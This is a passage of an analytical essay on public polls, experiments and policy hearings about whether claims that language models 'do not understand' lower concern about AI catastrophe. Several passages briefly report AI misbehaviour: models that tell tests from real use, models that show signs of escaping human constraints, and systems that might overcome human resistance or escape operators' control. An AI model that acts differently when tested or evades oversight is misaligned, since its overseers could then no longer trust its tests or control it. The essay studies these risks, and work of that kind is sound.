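The small share for definitions suggests that these speakers are not divided mainly over the meanings of words. Beliefs about understanding may still matter to them, because "language models understand nothing about the physical world" would count as a claim about current facts, not as a definition. The optimists' arguments are more informative. Koçak and colleagues found ten speakers who argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The argument that designed machines lack evolved drives, which LeCun has used, appeared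 six times. The first argument could rest on a denial that today's machines understand, but the second, like the view of AI as a tool in Field's survey, is about motivation.

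## What surveys and experiments with the public show

Few members of the public have thought much about machine understanding or AI risk, so phrases such as "stochastic parrot" or "just autocomplete" could sway them more easily than they sway researchers. US pollsters have often asked about AI's mind and about its dangers, but rarely in the same survey.

### What people believe about AI minds

The Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed US adults in 2021, 2023 and 2024 for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It asked whether any existing robots or AIs were sentient, defining sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In late 2024, 17 percent of 1,099 people said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). The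 share who said yes had been about the same in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and in 2023.

Other wordings give very different impressions. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 for the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The median answer was 5 percent for 2024, 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100. Among 582 AI researchers, the medians were 1, 25 and 70 percent. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a study in which most Americans saw at least some possibility that language models are conscious. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 5 percent sees some possibility but will probably answer no when asked whether AI is sentient.

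All these questions are about feeling. Psychologists distinguish experience, such as pain or pleasure, from agency, such as planning and self-control. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress that people can credit a machine with one and not the other. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they asked 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to rate how far language models have each of 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Capacities such as knowing, remembering and reasoning averaged 4.60. A second group, which included having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware, averaged 1.75, and bodily capacities averaged 1.12.

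The public therefore seems to credit chatbots with considerable functional understanding but not with consciousness or intentionality, so telling people that chatbots feel nothing mostly repeats what they already think. The 4.60 slightly overstates how much understanding the public accepts, because the first group of capacities also included doing computations, which few people doubt chatbots can do.

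Open-ended questions show how people picture AI when they aren't given a list of answers to choose from. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted about 90 percent of these into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. Another, the "synthesizer", grouped answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients. This metaphor is close to the stochastic parrot, except that a chef knows what he or she is combining.

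Cheng and colleagues then used a language model to score how human-like each metaphor was. The score compares the probability of "he" or "she" with the probability of "it" when the pronoun replaces "AI". "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as a human-like metaphor. The average score rose by 34 percent over the period, and a similar score for warmth rose by 41 percent, even though critics often called chatbots parrots or autocomplete during those months. These scores are indirect evidence of what people believe, because people can call AI an assistant without believing that it has a mind.

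### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has the most useful long series on public worry. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, then jumped to 52 percent by the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

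Gallup's polls found a later rise among adults under 30. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

In the newest polls, most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults held this view in February 2026, while 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said "too quickly". An October 2026 report from AP-NORC, a polling centre, is titled "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

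The largest rise in concern in the series came as the slogans were spreading. The phrase "stochastic parrot" became widely known after ChatGPT appeared, and in January 2024 the American Dialect Society named it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. If the slogans calmed people, they did not calm enough of them to prevent the rise.

But we can't tell from the rise what would have happened without the slogans, because ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all reached the public in the same few months. If nobody had called chatbots parrots, the share of people who were more concerned might have been 60 percent, or it might have been only 45 percent, since some people took the phrase as a warning. To find out from polls, we would need a similar population that encountered the chatbots but not the slogans, and there isn't one.

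The long plateau is just as ambiguous. Models became much better at mathematics between 2023 and 2026, yet Pew's figure changed by no more than a couple of points. Denials that the models understand may have kept it down. People may also have got used to AI, or may never have been worried about its mathematical ability. The question can also miss changes in opinion, because someone who becomes both more excited and more concerned may still give the same answer.

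Pew's question is also about daily life rather than catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities expect AI to put their personal information at risk, and CBS News (2026) found in May that most Americans expect it to take away jobs. People can hold both views and still dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

### Belief in a mind and fear of harm

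Surveys that asked the same people about machine minds and the dangers of AI are better evidence than these trends. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) covers only part of the possible link between denying that machines understand and views on AI policy.

Bullock and colleagues used an extra AIMS survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about risk, and the researchers averaged the ratings to measure perceived risk. One statement was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that robots and AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Agreement averaged 3.86 for the extinction statement, just below the middle of the scale, and 5.07 for the statement about future generations.

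Bullock and colleagues then compared people while holding constant their trust in government, in AI companies and in AI, along with age, politics and other characteristics. For each standard deviation of extra perceived risk, support for slowing AI development was 0.49 standard deviations higher and support for bans on advanced AI was 0.59 higher. On the seven-point scales, people whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher scored about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI and almost a full point higher on bans. Perceived risk was more strongly linked to support for these policies than any of the three kinds of trust was. So if a slogan did reduce perceived risk, it might well reduce support for regulation. They did not include belief in an AI's mind in the analysis, and their paper can't show whether it affects perceived risk.

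Respondents to the same survey also rated how far current language models "like ChatGPT" have 14 capacities. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) averaged these ratings into a score for perceived mind. People with higher scores tended to see less threat from AI and to be less cautious about it, which is the opposite of what the reassuring inference predicts.

The list of capacities partly explains this result. Three of the 14 were "upholding human values", "maintaining human-safe goals" and "being friendly with humans". People who think a chatbot has safe goals will see less threat from it, and saying that it has them also raises the mind score they give it. A general liking for AI could have the same effect, because enthusiasts may rate a chatbot highly on everything.

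The ratings also fell into three groups. The largest included thinking analytically, understanding human values, friendliness and safe goals, so people who rated the models as more analytical also tended to rate them as friendlier. The second included seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals, and the third included having feelings and experiencing emotions. Fear might well rise with ratings in the second group and fall with ratings in the first. Pauketat and colleagues recommend studying this, and anyone could check it because the data are public.

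In apparent contrast, Dreksler and colleagues found that many people connect consciousness with danger. In their survey, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed.

The two findings can both be true because one concerns the chatbots people already use and the other a possible future system that feels. A person may find ChatGPT clever and helpful and still fear a machine that could suffer and resent it. If so, being told that AI has no conscious experience could reassure that person about the future without changing their view of ChatGPT. The 59 percent is not itself evidence of complacency, because someone can think a conscious AI would be more dangerous than an unconscious one and still consider both dangerous.

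Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think any of the abilities in the survey required it. Denying that machines are conscious could therefore mislead people in a second way. Someone who believes that only a conscious machine could do a judge's work will conclude, on hearing that machines are not conscious, that judges' jobs are safe. This is a mistake about what machines can do, and it could lead to a mistake about danger.

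Studies of trust are harder to reconcile. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. Those who called it a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But Comșa cites a 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues in which people who thought an AI was conscious may have been less willing to follow its advice. Perhaps people want an adviser that is competent but has no interests of its own. "Belief in an AI's mind" covers several beliefs, which need not affect trust or fear in the same way.

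### Sentience bans and survey panels

Some of these results depend heavily on who answers and how researchers ask. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66 percent of those with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, up from 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about government bans on AI with subjective experience in 2024, but only 31 percent of the public agreed and 41 percent disagreed. Counting only those who agreed or disagreed would raise the 31 percent only to 43.

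Survey results also depend on where respondents come from. Many experiments use participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 people from Prolific as well as to its usual sample, which matched the census more closely. The Prolific group knew more about AI, and only 11 percent believed that sentient AI exists. They also saw less threat from AI, averaging 4.47 on the seven-point scale compared with 4.72 in the usual sample.

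Within the 2023 sample, people who saw less mind in AI tended to be more afraid of it, although comparing only these two groups would suggest the opposite. The Prolific group differed in education, politics, religion and experience with AI, but Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap by adjusting for such characteristics. The gap matters for experiments on slogans, because a slogan has less room to reduce perceptions of mind or danger among people who already see little of either in AI.

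### Changing the description

Experiments can test more directly how a description affects people's beliefs. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of saying that AI doesn't understand, by randomly assigning people to different descriptions of AI.

The 470 participants watched either one of three short videos about language models or no video. The "machine" video explained how a model generates text. The "tool" video described the tasks models are good for, and the "companion" video presented models as possible social partners with their own intentions. All three shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how models learn from data.

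As one might expect, viewers of the companion video rated the models higher than everyone else did, both for cognitive capacities (5.00 compared with 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 compared with 1.62). A video of less than five minutes can therefore change what people believe about an AI's mind, at least for a few minutes.

The machine video did not reduce these beliefs. This is not surprising for emotions, since people who have seen no video already put them near the bottom of the scale. But there was plenty of room for a lower opinion of the models' reasoning and knowledge, and learning how models produce text did not lead to one. People may find it easy to accept that a machine works by calculating probabilities and also that it knows things. (Turing had expected a description of the method to spoil the effect.)

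The machine video made people feel more positive about language models. On a seven-point scale of overall feeling, its viewers averaged 4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. This is the closest thing to experimental evidence that a mechanical description reassures people, but it is weak because Chen and colleagues did not ask about danger, and someone can feel positive about a technology and still think it might cause a disaster.

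In August 2025 they showed the same videos to another 604 people, who then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta might answer that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then add that the authorities have completely banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers like this.

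The same description therefore seems to have made people warmer towards language models in the first study, a mild form of reassurance, and more alert to the models' mistakes in the second, a mild form of caution.

Another experiment, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), drew users' attention to the randomness in a model's answers. The word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" refers to this randomness. This experiment too examined trust and human-like qualities, not danger.

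### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that talk of doom would draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited all the participants through Prolific. Most were American, and 1,500 were British.

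In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short opening texts, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across the three groups.

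The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance once we allow for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
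| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the figures in the other three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in June, when the sample was larger. In February the headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because one danger made the other easier to believe.

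Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than existential risks, whichever headlines they had read. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about the same, although they were asked to suppose that the outcome had happened. Anyone who pictured the literal end of humanity should have rated it far worse than biased hiring software, so many participants may have had something vaguer in mind.

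The results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which hearing about one danger makes people care less about another. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. The experiments also measured concern right after people saw a few headlines, not after months of coverage.

Other researchers doubt that warnings of extinction move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and see no connection between these warnings and their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, but no obvious interest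 in playing down the risk of extinction.

### An experiment on the claim itself

No published experiment appears to have told people that an AI does not understand and then measured how dangerous they think it is. Chen and colleagues varied how they described AI to participants but did not ask about danger. Hoes and Gilardi did ask, but what they varied was the warning participants received. Combining the two designs would be fairly simple.

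Everyone in such an experiment would read the same true account of what an AI system has done, such as finding serious weaknesses in widely used software while working alone for two days. One group would read nothing more. A second would also read that the system feels nothing, a third that it only predicts the next word and does not understand what it is doing, and a fourth that it has no goals of its own. A fifth would read that it does understand what it is doing. The experiment would test the three denials separately because Searle did not separate them in his argument, and the public may find only one of them comforting.

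Participants would then say how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe and, separately, whether they would let one run a power station unsupervised. The reassuring inference should lower their estimates of catastrophe, and the cautionary inference should make them less willing to leave a system in charge of the power station. Asking people to explain their answers would help reveal cases in which the denial calmed some readers and alarmed others. Researchers would also have to check whether the texts had changed what people believed about the system, since the machine video left such beliefs unchanged.

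The experiment would need to be large. Perceived risk in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, so with 116 people in each group, as in Chen and colleagues' first study, researchers would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points reliably would take about 1,000 people per group, or 5,000 in all, which is close to the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third study. A sample that matches the census would be better than one from Prolific.

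An effect of 0.2 points would by itself lower support for slowing AI by only about a tenth of a point, if Bullock and colleagues' figures reflect cause and effect. But people may hear the slogan that AI is just autocomplete every week for years, from commentators, colleagues and sometimes chatbots. To test repeated exposure, researchers could send participants a short article each week for several months, with or without the slogan, and ask them the questions about danger again some weeks after the last article.

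## What legislators and governments did with the argument

Since 2023, witnesses have told legislators in Washington and London that language models do not understand what they write, some to reassure them and others to warn them. When the governments and legislatures discussed here did less about catastrophic risk, they usually cited economic growth or foreign competition. None gave the claim about understanding as its reason. A House of Lords committee came closest, because part of its reasoning was that models did not yet have a certain ability.

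### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he recalls asking ChatGPT why it had chosen the themes it did, and he calls the "apparent reasoning" in its answer "pretty impressive".

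In written testimony quoted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that work like a phone's auto-complete function on a much larger scale. At the hearing he said that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that they had a great deal of control over how they used it.

Altman said this when Blumenthal asked him about danger. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have meant the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman went along with this and talked about employment, adding that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs". Gary Marcus, another witness, said he did not think unemployment was Altman's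 worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways.

Altman compared AI to a tool to reassure senators about jobs and control, but not to argue against regulation. He suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of ability. The exchange shows how a warning of extinction can turn into a discussion of employment without anyone denying that machines understand.

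Christina Montgomery of IBM also called AI "just a tool", but she wanted narrower rules than Altman did. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. This was the closest anyone came to arguing that AI needed less regulation because it was a tool. If a tool's danger depends only on how it is used, a government has little reason to license it before anyone has decided what to use it for.

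Marcus based his warning on the models' limits. He predicted that in twenty years people would laugh at how badly the models of 2023 planned and reasoned, and he guessed that artificial general intelligence might be fifty years away. Yet he called the models "bulls in a china shop" and asked for a Cabinet-level organisation, an international agency and safety trials before release, like those for new medicines.

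In September 2023 Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed licences for the most advanced models, an independent body to issue them, and liability for companies whose AI caused harm. Congress did not pass the plan. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of private forums that led to a "roadmap" in May 2024. It recommended $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Bender and Hanna, two of the best-known people who deny that AI understands, wanted the Senate to regulate more. In their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they complained that the forums had centred on industry and that the senators could have spent the time making useful laws.

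### Bender's presentations to policymakers

Emily Bender had already made her case to Congress in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), which she submitted to two House science subcommittees that October. She repeated her view that ChatGPT only produces likely words and that its users supply the meaning. She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions. If you ask the toy what to have for lunch and it replies "Signs point to yes", the exchange makes no sense, so you learn to ask only yes-or-no questions. She said people similarly phrase their prompts so that they can read ChatGPT's output as an answer.

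She thought computer code strengthens the illusion. To turn an English description into a program, a person has to think about the problem and break it into smaller ones. When ChatGPT produces a program from the same description, we assume it has done this too.

Bender argued that people who overlook their own part in making sense of an AI system's output can end up fearing "fantasy scenarios". She described existential risk as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us", and called talk of it "a deflection and a distraction". In her view, it blamed the technology instead of people's choices and drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased decisions in housing and the courts, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers.

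This is a clear case of the reassuring inference in an official record, though Bender applied it to only one kind of danger. The inference does not rebut Stuart Russell's warning, which does not depend on AI being sentient. Her point about human choices is also compatible with his warning, because a company that releases a system it cannot control is making a choice.

She asked Congress to require that people be told when they are looking at machine-made text or images, or when automation has played a part in a decision about them. She also wanted companies to document their training data and their systems' performance. She wanted it always to be clear which person or organisation is accountable for harm, and she wanted people harmed by an automated decision to have a way to challenge it. She also asked for public money for research on how technology affects society.

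In support of accountability, she wrote that computer programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility", and cited Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book. This denial supports regulation, because a person must answer for the harm if the machine cannot. Her measures would give developers some reason to be careful about large disasters as well as small ones. But they would not require anyone to check, before release, whether a system could help make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.

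Bender's own list of talks, the University of Washington's *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs*, includes a congressional round table on AI at work in September 2023, a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy in July 2025, and a UNESCO lecture in September 2025 on why schools need not accept AI as inevitable. It also notes that Congressman DeSaulnier cited *The AI Con*, her book with Hanna, in the House education committee. The list is evidence that policymakers have heard her and that at least one has used her work, but not that any of them dropped a measure against catastrophe. Most of these meetings were about subjects in which such a measure would be unlikely to come up.

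### The House of Lords report

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, began investigating language models in July 2023. Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models, gave evidence that September. He denied that models reason like people and played down existential risk, according to the committee's transcript, *Large language models* (2023).

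Blunsom said that people easily assume that models which interact like humans also reason like humans, and that "they do not". He concluded that nobody should rely on them for medical, legal or other decisions with serious consequences. He drew this cautionary inference although he had a commercial interest in selling the models. Earlier, in answer to a different question, he had told the committee that he did not see a strong existential risk from language models, at least not one that needed a national response like those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. He did not cite the models' poor reasoning as a reason for that view.

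Russell, appearing beside him, largely agreed about the models of the time. He thought they couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to do to overcome human resistance. AlphaGo, he said, could plan 60 to 80 moves ahead in go, but a robot may have to send its motors a command every thousandth of a second, so planning 70 steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People plan in broad terms first and settle the details as they go. For example, they decide to attend a committee meeting without deciding which foot to move first.

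Russell said that solving this problem would make AI far more useful and far more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be only five years left to prepare, and he could not say with certainty that it would take more than twenty. He added that some disasters need no planning. For example, he said, chatbots that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make countries more hostile to one another until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. "It frightened the life out of me," said Lord Griffiths, a member of the committee.

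Other evidence was more dismissive. At the first session, a witness said there is "no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", according to the UK Parliament transcript. In a written submission, McQuillan, of Goldsmiths, University of London, predicted that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He complained that the government's talk of existential threats left out "mundane" social and environmental harms. Like Bender, he still saw danger in AI, and he most feared that a sense of urgency about it would let people transform public services and other social systems without democratic debate.

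The House of Lords committee published *Large Language Models and Generative AI* in February 2024. It wrote that language models were designed around "probability and plausibility" rather than factual accuracy, and said this partly explained why they make things up. Because of this and other weaknesses, the committee thought it was unclear how soon anyone should connect the models to critical services such as power and water. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" on inequality, environmental harm and bias, which is how Bender and colleagues had meant people to use the paper.

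The committee also thought "catastrophic" events unlikely within three years but did not rule them out. It used the word for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds, a threshold much lower than the toll of a nuclear war. It was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and thought it "highly likely" that they would not within a decade.

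The committee listed mixed evidence for the second prediction. It cited Blunsom's opinion, Russell's point about planning, conflicting surveys, and researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that existential risk would require "meaningfully different" abilities. Two of these four concern what models could not yet do, so the committee's reassurance rested partly on a lack of functional understanding. But Russell had described a gap that researchers were working to close, and the committee quoted his remark about twenty years while omitting his colleagues' estimate of five. A missing ability is a good reason for confidence about the next three years, but not the next ten.

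The committee gave a different reason for asking the government to pay less attention to "high-stakes AI safety". It feared that Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on a few foreign companies. It said that concern about existential risk must not distract the government from opportunities and more immediate harms. But it wanted the new AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how catastrophes could happen and what the warning signs would be. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, a summary for the public, says that "a robot apocalypse is not likely", but calls for mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

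The House of Lords debated the report that November, as recorded in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, named competition, proportionate regulation and copyright as her three priorities. Lord Kamall, a member of the committee, began by explaining how language models work. He called catastrophic risk unlikely but not impossible, and asked the government about mandatory tests. Lord Strasburger said the committee's estimate of existential risk had not reassured him, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about loss of control.

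### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories discussed understanding as a human problem. They wrote that people do not fully understand what these models can do, which makes the models' behaviour hard to predict.

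Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, argued that a small, well-funded network had shaped what governments meant by safety. Ahmed traced this influence through online forums, career advice, hired forecasters, funded research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million, and feared that the network's ideas would crowd out work on problems such as discriminatory hiring software. Who paid for an idea may explain how it spread, but doesn't show whether it is false. Ahmed did not make the other argument open to critics of the summit, that the models understand nothing and so pose no such danger. A commenter below the article denied the danger in this more familiar way, asking how a model trained to respond to text prompts could "suddenly develop the desire and ability" to kill everyone.

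The later summits, the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi a year later, put less emphasis on safety and more on investment and spreading the benefits of AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for nearly opposite reasons, neither of which concerned whether machines understand. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said, among other things, that the text did not deal well enough with national security.

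The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant respects, such as working on their own. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Bengio's panel argued from abilities and observed behaviour, so someone who thinks no machine understands anything could accept its whole argument.

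### The American change of course in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later Trump signed a new order that made American "dominance" in AI the aim of policy. In Paris, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

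The reasons were growth and rivalry with China. Neither depends on a low opinion of what machines can do, and an official who expected AI to become extremely capable would have even more reason to want America to have it first. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 even mentions people's lack of understanding of AI as a problem, as at Bletchley. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends more research into how models work and tests for risks to national security.

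David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave a reason closer to the denial that machines understand. In August 2025 he wrote online that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, several companies had models of similar quality, and people still had to prompt them and check their work. His argument was about the pace of progress and what models could do without help, and he did not claim that they lacked meaning or consciousness.

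New evidence affects these reasons differently. Faster progress weakens an argument like Sacks's, and in 2026 models became much better at working alone. The argument from rivalry becomes more persuasive as AI improves, because losing the race would then have worse consequences. If officials had based the policy on denying that machines understand, a machine that settled famous open problems might have changed their minds, but it had no such bearing on the reasons they gave.

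Two other decisions still treated catastrophe as a serious risk, though they are easy to misread as reassurance. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did the damage. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and would no longer work on bias, one of Bender's concerns.

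Officials may have had reasons they never wrote down. For example, a minister who privately thinks chatbots are glorified autocomplete will find it easier to put growth first. Still, the reasons officials gave in public are better evidence than guesses about their private ones.

### The denial as a reason for rules

The denial has had a more visible effect on smaller questions, such as whether chatbots may pass for people. At the Senate hearing, Altman and Montgomery said that people should know when they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell them unless it is obvious. California passed a similar rule in 2025 for "companion" chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. These rules address Weizenbaum's worry that people confide in programs that only seem to understand. But people might want to know even if the machine did understand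 them, just as they want to know whether they are talking to a doctor or a salesman.

A Canadian tribunal and California's legislature have also rejected the idea that the machine could be to blame. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay. In 2025 California passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

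A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient", forbid them to own property or marry, and make the people who develop or use them liable for harm. Liability does not depend on that declaration, because employers often have to pay for the mistakes of their employees, who understand what they are doing. A legislature could hold companies liable for a conscious machine in the same way, and the rule would still apply if opinions about machine minds changed.

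Rules on automated decisions work similarly. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to some important decisions that software makes alone, and often a right to have a person review the decision. The case for these rights is strongest if software misses what matters in someone's unusual circumstances, as Bender argued when she told Congress that fair treatment requires discretion. If software came to handle unusual cases better than officials do, the law would need another justification, such as people's right to an explanation from someone accountable to them.

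### Warnings in late 2026

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

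*Qiushi* and Bengio's panel both base their warnings on how models behave and what they may become able to do, so the warnings do not depend on models having minds. This makes them harder to dismiss by saying that machines do not really understand. They are also easier to test, because the case for them would weaken if models stopped showing signs of evading control or if automated research failed to speed up progress.

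The essay also makes rivalry with China a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because it suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese leadership share the worry. China's economic planning agency promised that month to speed up both AI legislation and safety standards. But governments often warn about a technology while racing to develop it, so the essay does not show that China will slow down.

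In the United States, AI was a newly prominent issue in that month's congressional elections, which the Democrats won by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale reported in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Objecting to higher electricity bills does not require a view on machine understanding. The newsletter Transformer judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that AI had decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety had done well and those funded by the industry badly. It said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any law would still need Trump's signature.
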